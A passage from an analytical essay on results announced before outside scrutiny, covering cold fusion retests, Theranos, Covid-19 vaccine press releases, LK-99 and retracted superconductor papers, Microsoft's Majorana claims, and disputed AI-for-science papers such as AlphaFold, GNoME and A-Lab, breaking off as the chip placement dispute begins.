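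The reviewers were split on the evidence for excess power, according to Physics Today's *Cold fusion gets chilly encore*. Most, including some who accepted that evidence, wrote that the effects were not repeatable and had not grown in over a decade of work, and that many experiments were poorly documented. The lack of growth is a bad sign because researchers usually learn to strengthen a real effect, while an error tends to stay near the limit of what the instruments can measure. Still, the reviewers were nearly unanimous that funding agencies should consider well-designed individual proposals. Some LENR researchers later complained that no funding followed.

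Chubb (2010), in *Cold fusion and reproducibility*, claimed that researchers had since reproduced the effects and understood the early failures. ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, was sympathetic enough to hold a workshop on low-energy nuclear reactions (LENR) in 2021, but it said in the announcement that there was still no widely accepted experiment that worked on demand.

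### Google's re-examination

By then Google had paid for the kind of test that the field's supporters had long wanted. Matt Trevithick, a Google programme manager, had worked for a company that helped with LENR research, and he thought scientists had settled the question too quickly. In 2015 he recruited researchers from the University of British Columbia (UBC), MIT, the University of Maryland and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. About 30 people eventually took part. The University of Maryland's *Scientists revisit the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) describes them as a "peer group" with a strict internal review process, which began by vetting earlier claims.

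Greshko (2019) reported in *Cold fusion remains elusive* that the researchers agreed from the start to publish everything, including failures. They then spent several months cutting a list of possible experiments down to three.

The first dealt with a popular explanation for the failures of 1989. Supporters held that excess heat appears only when palladium contains at least seven deuterium atoms for every eight palladium atoms. Earlier researchers had estimated this ratio from the metal's electrical resistance, but the Google team found errors in that method and instead used X-rays to measure how much the metal had swelled. Such high ratios proved extremely difficult to reach.

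For the second, the team heated metal powders in hydrogen, which the Italian inventor Andrea Rossi and others had claimed would produce heat. Ordinary instruments could easily give false readings at the temperatures and pressures involved, so the UBC group built four of the world's most precise calorimeters. The group ran 420 trials, and none clearly produced excess heat.

The third followed up a 1990s report from Los Alamos National Laboratory that an electrified palladium wire in a cloud of charged deuterium made extra tritium. Thomas Schenkel's group at Berkeley found no extra tritium. It did find fusion happening 100 to 160 times more often than expected, though still extremely rarely.

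Google had spent $10 million by May 2019, when the team published its overall findings in *Nature*. The team had found no evidence for the 1989 claim, but it had produced ten refereed papers, including the *Nature* paper, and three preprints.

This approach to testing a disputed claim has several strengths. A promise to publish every result removes the bias that made the first reports of 1989 misleadingly positive. The team also found the faults in its measuring methods before relying on them, and it went to the press only after it had a refereed paper. The drawback was secrecy, because outsiders did not know the project existed until 2019 and so could not comment on its choice of experiments.

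Messinger and colleagues object that these were not replications either, because nobody wrote down the original procedures in enough detail, and they prefer the term "independent approximations". The team itself allowed that the debunking might have been premature, since nobody had credibly created the conditions that cold fusion supposedly requires, though it thought continued scepticism was justified. The objection has some merit, but it would protect the 1989 claim from any negative result. If the original procedures are lost, the original heat measurements are weak evidence, and supporters need a new experiment that others can repeat.

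### Fusion under an ion beam

ARPA-E drew much the same conclusion. It called for proposals in 2022 and put about $10 million into eight projects to find one "reference experiment" that would work in any competent laboratory. It gave radiation detection priority over heat measurement, because a small surplus of heat is easy to mismeasure and does not show that a nuclear reaction occurred. It also paid for separate teams to help with radiation detection and materials analysis.

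The best-known recent result came from the University of British Columbia, with money from a private foundation. The university's *35 years after the original claim of “cold fusion”* (2025) announced a paper in *Nature* on the Thunderbird Reactor, a benchtop particle accelerator. The reactor drives deuterium ions from a plasma into one side of a palladium target, while an electrochemical cell pushes more deuterium into the metal from the other side. Switching on the electrochemistry raised the fusion rate by 15%. The reactor produced no net energy, and the university said the increase did not imply a path to energy production.

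The Thunderbird Reactor result is a different claim from the one made in 1989. The Utah cells ran on a few volts, and the main evidence for fusion was unexplained heat. In the Thunderbird Reactor, fusion happens with or without the electrochemistry, because the ions hit the target with thousands of times more energy than electrolysis could give them. The 15% increase means 115 fusions where there would otherwise have been 100, while producing one watt of heat takes 1.7 trillion fusions a second. Ball, in *Has the case for fusion gone cold*, gives the ordinary explanation that packing deuterium into the metal makes an incoming ion more likely to hit some. He thinks the result does nothing to vindicate Fleischmann and Pons.

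*Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues, 2025) describes an ARPA-E-funded experiment that used palladium and titanium foils a quarter of a millimetre thick, again with an ion beam on one side and an electrochemical cell on the other. The researchers lowered the collision energy from 6.5 to 0.25 kiloelectronvolts (keV) and counted the protons and neutrons emitted. The fusion rate levelled off below 2.5 keV, although it should fall steeply as the energy drops. At the lowest energy, it was more than 10¹⁸ times what theory predicts for bare nuclei.

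That number sounds enormous because the predicted rate is so tiny. At these energies nuclei fuse by quantum tunnelling, which means that they occasionally get through the electrical repulsion between them without having enough energy to overcome it. For two bare deuterium nuclei the chance depends mainly on the factor

e^(−√(986/E)), where E is the collision energy in keV.

This is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ at 6.5 keV and 5 × 10⁻²⁸ at 0.25 keV. Even multiplied by 10¹⁸, the second figure is nearly 10,000 times smaller than the first. Karahadian and colleagues wrote that their fusion rates were many orders of magnitude too low for energy production.

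They also ran the electrochemistry with the beam off, and the proton signal fell to background. This part of their work was the closest to the Utah experiment, and the result was negative, although they used a different electrolyte and were not looking for heat.

A group at the University of Szczecin in Poland has also seen the levelling-off, using its own accelerator. Czerski, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal deuteron-deuteron fusion in metallic targets*, found it in titanium and palladium, after an earlier result with zirconium. The energy of the protons suggested that the fusing nuclei were almost at rest. The group proposes that each beam ion briefly heats a tiny track through the metal to around 1,000 kelvin, letting the deuterium there move about and occasionally fuse. Karahadian and colleagues suggest instead that the metal's electrons shield the nuclei from each other more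 effectively at some depths than at others, or that an unknown nuclear resonance is involved.

If the Szczecin explanation is right, it is probably the most encouraging development so far for Price and his co-authors. It involves fusion between nearly motionless nuclei inside palladium, which is closer to what Fleischmann had in mind than anything in the UBC paper. But the process still needs a beam to heat the track, and neither group has reported useful heat.

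### Musser and Price in 2026

Messinger and colleagues are nearly certain that scientific gatekeepers were reckless in dismissing cold fusion so quickly and scornfully. They think it highly probable that interesting new science was lost as a result. They also see a significant, though hard to estimate, chance that the world missed an important technology.

The beam experiments give some support to the claim about interesting science, but much less to the claim that journals refused to consider it. Jirohta Kasagi's group in Japan reported strongly enhanced fusion in metals under a beam in a physics journal as early as 2002. There is little evidence for a lost technology. Messinger and colleagues point to Clean Planet, a Japanese company that has worked with a boiler manufacturer since 2021 and won a billion-yen grant from Tokyo's government in 2025. Investors and officials evidently take the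 company seriously, but it has not released a working reactor.

The science writer George Musser took up the question in *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026). He had written an article that spring on scientists' aversion to risk, and Price replied on Bluesky, citing his own new paper on attitudes to cold fusion. Musser describes Price as complaining that scientists have been too dismissive both of cold fusion and of the suggestion that they have been too dismissive. Musser himself points to a thriving research programme with exotic atoms, which won't solve the energy crisis but does stretch the boundaries of physics. An exotic atom has another particle, such as a muon, in place of one of its usual ones, so success there would not show that the palladium cell works.

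Musser mentions that a journal had just rejected Price's paper, "as if to prove his point". One rejection is weak evidence for that point, since journals reject papers for many reasons. *Nature*, the journal that Messinger and colleagues criticise most, published both the Google team's findings and the UBC experiment.

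## Other results announced early, from Theranos to Microsoft's quantum chip

Biogen's interferon and the Utah fusion cells both reached the press before outside scientists could examine the evidence. The interferon was real, but the fusion claim failed, so announcing a result early doesn't settle whether it is right. In several later cases from medicine and physics, either an early announcement held up or a refereed paper did not.

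### Theranos and stealth research

Theranos, a California company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, promised to run common blood tests quickly and cheaply on a few drops from a fingertip. Its valuation rose from $200 million in 2007 to $9 billion in 2014, according to *Sorry you asked?*, a history of American patent disputes over genetic tests. Major drug and biotechnology firms mostly declined to invest, and most investors were wealthy individuals.

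John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, noticed that Theranos was widely covered in newspapers but almost absent from journals. Ioannidis (2015), in *Stealth research*, reported that a search of the medical database PubMed on 5 January 2015 found only two papers with Theranos employees as authors, both on unrelated subjects. BioSpace's *JAMA Questions Theranos's Approach to Science* reports that he accepted that companies mainly want to develop products and that journals can be hostile to innovation. He objected that stealth research, which is kept out of refereed journals, creates "total ambiguity about what evidence can be trusted". The Stanford Daily reported that Theranos's lawyers pressed him to recant or soften this criticism, and that he declined.

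Ioannidis's point was that he had no data on the blood tests, so he had not shown that they were inaccurate. The evidence came later. In October 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing former employees, that Theranos ran only a small fraction of its tests on its own device. In 2016 researchers at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York reported that Theranos flagged results as abnormal 1.6 times as often as two ordinary laboratories did. They had sent 60 healthy volunteers in Arizona to buy tests from all three in July 2015. Theranos voided two years of results from its device in 2016 and had closed by 2018. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

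Peer review alone might not have stopped Theranos, but a paper comparing its device's results with a standard laboratory's on the same samples would have given other chemists a specific claim to test years earlier.

Ioannidis and two colleagues later checked whether Theranos was unusual. They counted the papers published by 47 health start-ups that were each worth over $1 billion while private. The 18 that were still private had published 425 papers, of which 34 were highly cited, according to MedCity News (2019). The 29 that had been sold or listed on a stock market had published 413, of which 47 were highly cited. Healthcare Dive reported that 22 of the 47 companies had no highly cited papers. Two firms, 23andMe and Adaptive Biotechnologies, published nearly half of the start-ups' papers.

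Citations are a crude measure, because a much-cited paper may have nothing to do with the product and a sound trial of a useful device may rarely be cited. The companies also had little financial reason to publish. *Voice is the New Blood*, a study of start-ups that try to detect illness from speech recordings, cites a finding that publication had no effect on a company's valuation.

### The Covid-19 vaccines

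On 9 November 2020 Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech announced in a press release, without a paper or preprint, that their Covid-19 vaccine was more than 90% effective. They reported that 43,538 people had enrolled and that 94 had fallen ill with confirmed Covid-19, but not how many of the 94 had received the vaccine.

Readers could work out the important part anyway. Half of the volunteers had received a placebo, so the vaccine's efficacy was roughly

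1 − (cases in the vaccine group ÷ cases in the placebo group).

For the vaccine's efficacy to exceed 90%, at most 8 of the 94 cases could be in the vaccine group, because 8 cases give an efficacy of 90.7% (1 − 8/86) and 9 give 89.4% (1 − 9/85). If the vaccine did nothing, each case would be equally likely to fall in either group, and the chance of a split at least that uneven would be less than one in 100 quadrillion.

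This reasoning works only if the company could not choose what to count after seeing the results. In September, Pfizer had published a trial protocol that defined a case, set the numbers of cases that would trigger an analysis, and fixed the threshold for success. Neither the volunteers nor the doctors assessing them knew who had received the vaccine, and an independent committee reviewed the results before the company announced them. Pfizer did change one part of the plan, dropping a first analysis at 32 cases after discussions with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

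The final count was 170 cases, 8 of them in the vaccine group, for an efficacy of 95%. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the paper on 10 December. Two days earlier, the FDA had released its own assessment, after its staff examined the trial data in far more detail than a journal's referees normally would. The announcement was also a financial event, and Pfizer's chief executive sold $5.6 million of shares on the day of the announcement, under a plan he had set up beforehand.

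On 23 November 2020 AstraZeneca, which developed its vaccine with the University of Oxford, announced an average efficacy of 70%, pooled from two trials in Britain and Brazil. Efficacy was 62% for people who received two full doses and 90% for 2,741 people whose first dose was half as large. The press release did not mention that the half dose began as an error in measuring the vaccine's strength, or that everyone who received it was 55 or younger. Later analysis suggested that the longer gap between their doses mattered more than the smaller first dose.

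A larger trial, mainly in the United States, was supposed to clear this up. On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced an efficacy of 79%, based on 141 cases up to 17 February. The trial's independent monitoring board had seen more recent data, and that night it told the company and the US government that the figure might be based on outdated information. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made the objection public within hours. According to the board's letter, which newspapers obtained, the newer data suggested 69–74%. On 25 March AstraZeneca announced 76%, based on 190 cases, and the refereed paper in September reported 74%.

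The vaccine worked, and the correction was only a few percentage points. The correction took three days because people outside the company already had the data and were willing to contradict the company in public. Without them, readers might have waited six months for the paper. For both vaccines, the most important safeguards were in place before the announcement and did not come from journals.

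### LK-99 and the refereed superconductors

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance. Known superconductors need extreme cold, enormous pressure or both, so one that worked in an ordinary room could transform power lines and magnets. On 22 July 2023, researchers in South Korea posted two preprints claiming that a grey-black material they had made, called LK-99, was such a superconductor. They reported that it stayed superconducting up to about 127°C at normal pressure. Their evidence included a sharp drop in resistance near 104°C and a video of a flake half-floating above a magnet.

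The preprints also included the recipe, which was to grind common compounds of lead and copper with phosphorus and bake the mixture in a sealed tube. This took a few days in a furnace that most materials laboratories own. Groups in India and China had made samples by the end of July and found no superconductivity. A Peking University team showed that ordinary magnetism could make flakes half-float. A chemist in Illinois pointed out that the drop in resistance came from copper sulphide, an impurity that the recipe produces and that changes its crystal structure at about 104°C. A group in Beijing confirmed this by measurement. A Max Planck institute in Stuttgart then grew pure crystals, without the copper sulphide, and found that they were insulators. On 16 August, 25 days after the preprints, *Nature*'s news section reported that the mystery was solved.

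Laboratories copying a cold fusion cell from photographs could never be sure that they had built it correctly. Teams testing LK-99 reproduced the odd signals that the original authors had seen and then explained them, which is much more convincing than failing to find them. The LK-99 authors were wrong and had announced their result without review, but because they were open about their work, the mistake did little harm.

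Ranga Dias, a physicist at the University of Rochester, had taken the conventional route. *Nature* refereed and published both of his group's claims of room-temperature superconductivity but later retracted them.

| Claim | First public | Refereed first? | What outsiders could work with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LK-99, up to 127°C at normal pressure | Preprints, July 2023 | No | A full recipe with cheap ingredients | Explained away in 25 days |
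| Carbon, sulphur and hydrogen, 15°C at 2.6 million atmospheres | *Nature*, October 2020 | Yes | Processed data; few laboratories could reach the pressure | Retracted after 23 months |
| Lutetium, hydrogen and nitrogen, 21°C at 10,000 atmospheres | *Nature*, March 2023 | Yes | A recipe; one outside group received samples | Retracted after 8 months |

The last column makes the preprint look somewhat better than it should, because a retraction takes longer than a refutation. Within about a week of the 2023 paper, a group at Nanjing University reported that it had made a similar lutetium compound and found no superconductivity. The 2020 claim was much harder to test. Jorge Hirsch, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, spent about a year trying to get the raw magnetic measurements. When the authors released them, he and Dirk van der Marel of the University of Geneva found that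 the measurements did not fit the published curves in the way the paper described. *Nature* retracted the paper in September 2022 over the authors' objections, and published their 2023 paper less than six months later.

Eight of the second paper's eleven authors eventually asked the journal to retract it. In 2024 an investigation for the university concluded that Dias had fabricated and falsified data. Referees take the measurements on trust, so they cannot easily detect such misconduct.

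### Microsoft and the Majorana

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a mixture of 0 and 1. Ordinary qubits lose their state easily. Microsoft has spent nearly twenty years on a sturdier kind, the topological qubit, which relies on Majorana zero modes. These are collective states of electrons that should appear in pairs, one at each end of a thin superconducting wire. The qubit's value depends on whether the wire holds an even or odd number of electrons, a property called parity. Since the two ends share this information, a disturbance at one end should not change it.

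In 2018 Leo Kouwenhoven's Microsoft-supported group at Delft University of Technology reported strong evidence for Majorana states in *Nature*. Theory predicts that a wire with a Majorana at its end has a conductance of exactly 2e²/h, where e is the electron's charge and h is Planck's constant, or a resistance of about 13,000 ohms. The conductance should also stay at that value, forming a plateau, when the experimenter slightly changes the magnetic field or either of two control voltages.

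Sergey Frolov of the University of Pittsburgh and Vincent Mourik of the University of New South Wales, both former members of the group, compared the published figures with the raw data and found that they did not match. The university then asked four physicists to investigate. In *Nature paper “Quantized Majorana conductance” Report from independent experts*, Brouwer, Ensslin and colleagues found that the group had made more than 60 devices, measured 11 of them extensively and seen roughly the behaviour it hoped for in two. In the main device, the peak conductance varied from about 0.8 to 1.3 times the predicted value, depending on the settings, and the group showed a measurement that reached 1.0. That measurement looked like a plateau because a stray charge had moved during the scan and reset the device. The group also cropped one graph at the point where the conductance was rising past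 the predicted value.

The authors later discovered that they had miscalibrated the measurement. They had been looking for a plateau at the predicted value, but the best one was really at 1.1 times that value. Brouwer and colleagues saw no sign of fabrication and concluded that the authors had "fooled themselves". They also thought a careful reader could have spotted several of the faults in the published figures, which suggests that the referees missed something. Other faults were visible only in data that the referees never had.

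*Nature* retracted the paper on 8 March 2021 and another Majorana paper with Delft co-authors in April 2022. The university found negligence but no breach of scientific integrity, according to *Timeline retracted Majorana papers* from QuTech, the Delft institute where the group worked. QuTech now publishes the raw data behind its figures. Microsoft has since said that the retracted work took place outside its laboratories and that it did not review the data (Nellis 2026, Reuters). That is only a partial defence, because Kouwenhoven had directed Microsoft's own quantum laboratory at Delft since 2016, according to *Retraction of Nature paper puts Majorana research on a new path* (Hellemans 2021).

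On 19 February 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced Majorana 1, a chip with what it called the world's first topological qubits. The company wrote that it had put eight of them on a chip designed for a million, that the "foundational technology is proven", and that it would build a fault-tolerant prototype in "years, not decades". It cited data it had shown at a meeting and a paper by its own researchers that *Nature* published the same day.

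The paper made a narrower claim. The researchers had measured the parity of a single wire in one shot, with an error of about 1%, and found that it flipped by itself roughly once a millisecond. This was a technical advance, but other electronic states in such wires can look much like Majoranas. *Nature*'s editors consulted two of the referees again and warned in the published review file that the results "do not represent evidence for the presence of Majorana zero modes".

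Refereeing therefore kept the larger claim out of the journal, but not out of the press release. The warning was also easy to miss. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just written a guide to the announcement, learned of it from his readers, as he noted in *FAQ on Microsoft’s topological qubit thing*. In *Experts weigh in on Microsoft’s topological qubit claim* (Ball, 2025), Winfried Hensinger, a physicist at the University of Sussex, worried that people would think a *Nature* paper supported the qubit claim. Chetan Nayak, who leads Microsoft's quantum hardware work, said the team had obtained its evidence for a qubit after submitting the paper in March 2024. That explains why the announcement claimed more than the paper, but Microsoft could have posted a preprint with the new data.

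Nayak presented that data at the American Physical Society's meeting on 18 March. A working qubit of this design needs two kinds of measurement. The Z measurement, which the *Nature* paper had covered, checks the parity of one wire. The X measurement involves both wires and tests whether the device can hold a mixture of 0 and 1. Rini's *Microsoft’s Claim of a Topological Qubit Faces Tough Questions* reports that the X data looked like random noise, and that Nayak acknowledged the two expected levels appeared only after statistical processing. Opinions varied more than the headlines suggested. In Science News' *Physicists are mostly unconvinced by Microsoft’s new topological quantum chip*, Sankar Das Sarma, a theorist who helped to propose the approach, was persuaded by the Z measurement, while Kartiek Agarwal of Argonne National Laboratory saw positive signs but thought it premature to call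 the device a qubit.

The full measurements came out in July 2025, five months after the announcement, in the preprint *Distinct Lifetimes for XX and ZZ Loop Measurements in a Majorana Tetron Device*. The average time between flips was 12.4 milliseconds for Z and 14.5 microseconds for X, about 850 times shorter. Roughly one X reading in six was wrong.

Microsoft announced a successor, Majorana 2, on 2 June 2026, again with a preprint that no journal had refereed. The company now aimed for practical quantum computing by 2029, according to Howlett (2026), in *Microsoft announces an upgrade to its quantum chip*. The team had replaced the chip's aluminium with lead, and *20 Second Parity Lifetime in an InAs--Pb Tetron Device* (2026) reports a parity lifetime about 1,600 times longer than the earlier Z figure. The new lifetime mainly reflects how well the chip keeps out stray electrons, which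 is useful in any such device but does not show that the states inside it are Majoranas. In February, QuTech (2026) announced that a Delft team had read out parity in single shots by a different method. That makes the measurement itself more credible, though the team was not testing Microsoft's chip.

On 24 June *Nature* published Henry Legg's refereed critique of the 2025 paper, with a reply from Microsoft. Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, argued that the software Microsoft used to find promising settings gave inconsistent results, and that a larger dataset, which the company had released but left out of the paper, showed only noise. Microsoft answered that the software was a practical tuning tool. Nayak told Reuters that arguing about it was like debating whether flight is possible while standing next to an airplane. Legg had made a similar case against Microsoft's methods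 at the March 2025 meeting and in a preprint, so specialists knew of the objection more than a year before it appeared in the journal.

*Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft's 'topological qubit' doesn't hold up* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Nayak has also pointed to the US defence research agency DARPA, whose experts examined public and confidential results before admitting Microsoft to the final phase of a quantum computing programme. Few companies accept this much outside scrutiny. But when DARPA selected Microsoft for an earlier phase, the question was whether it could plausibly build a useful machine in a reasonable time, which is different from whether it has made a Majorana. As of June 2026, Microsoft had not published that discovery in a refereed journal. Javad Shabani, a physicist at New York University, told Rini that a different experiment, in which pairs of Majoranas fuse,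 would convince him. *Nature*'s editors had described the 2025 device as a possible platform for such future experiments.

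## AI claims about proteins, materials and chip design, 2020 to 2024

*Nature* peer-reviewed the superconductor and Majorana papers that it later retracted, as well as most of the disputed AI claims of 2020 to 2024. In that period, Google's researchers made or helped make six prominent claims about AI in biology, medicine, materials science and engineering. All six appeared in *Nature*, and outside scientists objected strongly to five of them. The exception was AlphaFold 2, which the company announced more than seven months before publishing the paper.

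### AlphaFold 2 and the blind test

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Biologists had tried for about fifty years to compute it from the order of the amino acids alone. On 30 November 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, announced that its program AlphaFold 2 could do this for most proteins.

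The evidence came from CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest that academic researchers have run every two years since 1994. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have just worked out, or soon will, but have not published. Competitors receive only the amino acid sequences and have three days or three weeks, depending on the category, to send back predicted structures. Independent assessors, who know each competitor only by a number, then compare the predictions with the laboratory results.

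For the main score, an assessor lays the predicted structure over the real one. The assessor then finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is roughly the size of an atom) and averages the four:

score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

CASP, a protein structure prediction contest, scores each prediction by averaging the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their positions in the experimental structure. If those percentages are 70, 90, 98 and 100, the score is 89.5. CASP's co-founder John Moult regards a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result. In CASP14, the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 overall and 87.0 for the hardest proteins, which resembled no known structure. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best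 group.

A company that runs its own test picks the examples, the competitors and the scoring method, and it can try several versions of a program before reporting one. DeepMind controlled none of this at CASP, the protein structure prediction contest. It could not have trained on the answers, which were unpublished, and it could not leave out the proteins it got wrong. The other groups entered their own methods, so DeepMind could not make a competing method look worse by running it badly.

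The results were so good that the organisers wondered whether there had been cheating. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, gave AlphaFold an extra protein whose structure his laboratory had failed to solve in ten years. Using AlphaFold's prediction, his team made sense of its old X-ray data in half an hour.

The CASP contest showed how accurate AlphaFold 2's predictions were, but other researchers could not run the program until DeepMind released the code with its *Nature* paper on 15 July 2021. By then David Baker's group at the University of Washington had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, using the outline DeepMind gave at the CASP meeting. The announcement's claim about solving the protein folding problem was also too broad, because AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but does not explain how the chain folds into it.

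AlphaFold 2 is now an ordinary research tool, with a public database of more than 200 million predicted structures. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker. Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with X-ray data from crystals and found that even some predictions rated very high confidence were wrong in places. They advised biologists to treat a prediction as a hypothesis.

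### AlphaFold 3 without its code

AlphaFold 3, published in *Nature* on 8 May 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and possible drugs. The main evidence was a comparison with rival programs on published structures newer than those the model was trained on. That is a sensible design, but DeepMind ran the test itself.

The paper described the method in detail but did not include the code. Outsiders could use a website that at first allowed ten predictions a day and offered only a fixed list of small molecules, so a chemist could not try it on a new drug. *Nature* normally expects authors to share their code, but its editors had made an exception. One of the referees, Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, said he had repeatedly asked for the code during the review and had not received it. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest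 to the journal. In an editorial, *Nature* cited biosecurity and argued that journals should engage with companies, which otherwise often publish nothing.

Within a week of publication, DeepMind promised to release AlphaFold 3 within six months, and it released the program on 11 November 2024. Anyone can download the code, but the trained model is available only to academics, on request and for non-commercial use. Several groups had already built their own versions from the published description, and that month researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, which companies can use freely. The protest over access largely succeeded, but it did not uncover an error in the accuracy figures.

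### The breast cancer screening exchange

*Nature* had faced the same complaint four years earlier. On 1 January 2020 it published a paper by Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google on an AI system that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. They tested it on old images from 25,856 women in Britain and 3,097 in the United States, whose later diagnoses were known. The system's false alarm rate was lower than that of the radiologists who originally read the images, by 1.2 percentage points in Britain and 5.7 in the United States. Its rate of missed cancers was lower by 2.7 points in Britain and 9.4 in the United States.

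In October Benjamin Haibe-Kains, a cancer researcher in Toronto, and more than 20 co-authors replied in *Nature*. They objected that nobody could check these figures, because Google had released neither the code nor the trained model, though they did not dispute the figures themselves. The paper also omitted settings needed to rebuild the system, such as how the researchers had randomly altered images during training. Haibe-Kains and colleagues wrote that this undermined the paper's scientific value. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) attributes to them the stronger view that such a model's outputs cannot count as scientific results.

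McKinney and colleagues answered that much of their code depended on Google's internal systems, and that a diagnostic program is a medical device that could do harm if people used it without regulatory oversight. They also published an addendum with many of the missing settings. Researchers could apply for access to the British images, but the American hospital's images were not available.

A hospital could run the system on its own archived images without receiving the code, so the concern about safety, though reasonable, does not rule out an outside check. Another team could use the settings in the addendum to train a similar system on its own data, but that would not test the system in the paper. The paper has not been retracted, and in 2022 Google licensed the technology to iCAD, a maker of mammography software.

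### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

On 29 November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, which the company called equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper the same day. The crystals were computer predictions, and the number depends on what counts as stable.

Here, a crystal is stable if no mixture of other known crystals with the same overall composition has lower energy. Suppose chemists know an element A, with an energy of zero, and a compound AB, with an energy of −1.0 electronvolts per atom. Someone proposes A₃B, at −0.6. Its four atoms could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of A, but that mixture averages −0.5 per atom, so A₃B counts as stable. Then someone proposes A₂B, at −0.9. The four atoms of A₃B could form one unit of A₂B and one atom of A, which averages −0.675, so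 A₃B no longer counts as stable.

GNoME generated candidate crystals either by replacing elements in known crystals with chemically similar ones or by starting from a chemical formula and trying random arrangements of the atoms. A neural network estimated each candidate's energy and discarded the unpromising ones. The team then calculated the energies of the remaining crystals with density functional theory, a standard approximation in quantum mechanics, and used the results to train the network further. After six rounds, more than 80% of the candidates from the first method were stable according to these calculations, up from less than 6% at the start.

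The 2.2 million crystals were stable compared with those already in the databases. When the team compared them with each other as well, 381,000 remained stable. The researchers reported that 736 of their structures matched crystals that other laboratories had made independently, which is good evidence that the method can find real crystals. But 736 is only about 0.2% of 381,000, and we can infer little from the matches about how many of the others a chemist could make. The calculations apply at absolute zero and do not show how to make the crystals.

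Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list in the journal *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. Many entries were close variants of known compounds, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. Some showed elements in an ordered arrangement, when in a real crystal they would probably be mixed at random. They also objected to calling the entries materials, a term they reserve for compounds with some demonstrated function.

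Later writers have sometimes exaggerated this criticism. Mossel writes that Cheetham and Seshadri demonstrated that a significant portion of the structures were chemically unstable or trivial variations. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) more accurately reports that they found little evidence of candidates meeting all three standards. Cheetham and Seshadri used their expertise to review parts of the list but did not try to make the crystals. Google DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed to the hundreds of structures that other laboratories had made. Most of the structures on GNoME's list remain untested in 2026, so the list is best regarded as a large set of suggestions.

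### A-Lab and the meaning of "new"

A second *Nature* paper published the same day seemed to supply some of the missing tests. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that in 17 days A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had made 41 of the 58 novel compounds it attempted (71%). The targets came from calculations by Google DeepMind and the Materials Project, a public database. Two of GNoME's authors also co-wrote this paper.

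The robots mixed powders, baked them and then measured the product by X-ray diffraction. X-rays of wavelength λ reflect strongly from layers of atoms a distance d apart only at angles θ where

2d sin θ = nλ, with n a whole number.

Each crystal gives its own pattern of peaks. A-Lab's software compared the measured pattern with those it had computed for the target and likely by-products. It then adjusted a model of the mixture until the computed pattern fitted the measured one, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. An attempt counted as a success if the target made up more than half of the powder.

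Peaks from different crystals can overlap in X-ray diffraction, and two similar structures can give nearly the same pattern. The most important example here is disorder, in which two metals in a compound, for instance, share the same positions at random instead of alternating in fixed ones. The ordered version has a few additional weak peaks. A-Lab's targets were all ordered, because disorder takes a lot of computation to model. If the additional peaks are missing, the robot has probably made the disordered version, which chemists may have known about for decades.

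Josh Leeman and colleagues at Princeton and University College London checked A-Lab's published patterns by hand and posted their results in January 2024. They covered 43 products, two more than the headline figure, and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Some of the computed curves fitted the measurements badly. They thought the product was probably a known disordered compound in about two-thirds of the cases. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads A-Lab, conceded that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

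*Nature* published an *Author Correction* in 2026, more than two years after the paper. In it, Szymanski and colleagues report that they reanalysed the patterns by hand and that referees checked this work. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. Of the other 40, they confirmed the software's conclusion for 36 and found the results for four inconclusive. The revised success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63%. They also wrote that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The paper's title is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

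The two sides ended up further apart on identification than on novelty. Leeman and colleagues doubted many of the identifications, while the A-Lab team still defends 36 of them. The team has given up the novelty claim that attracted most of the attention. A robotic laboratory that makes 36 intended compounds in 17 days is still useful, but as a demonstration of automation. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends that future laboratories of this kind confirm ambiguous X-ray results with a second, independent type of measurement.

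The referees missed these problems, but a few outside chemists were able to find them within weeks because the authors had published the diffraction patterns. The confusion over novelty has also recurred. In 2026 Mikkel Juelsholt reported that MatterGen, a Microsoft system that proposes new materials, had predicted compounds that were already in its training data.

### Google's chip placement method

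In the dispute over Google's chip design method, the designs used in the main comparison have stayed private. The method places a chip's large components, called macros, which are mostly blocks of memory. Their positions affect wire length, power use and whether signals arrive on time. Google's researchers first described the method in a preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), and *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in June 2021.

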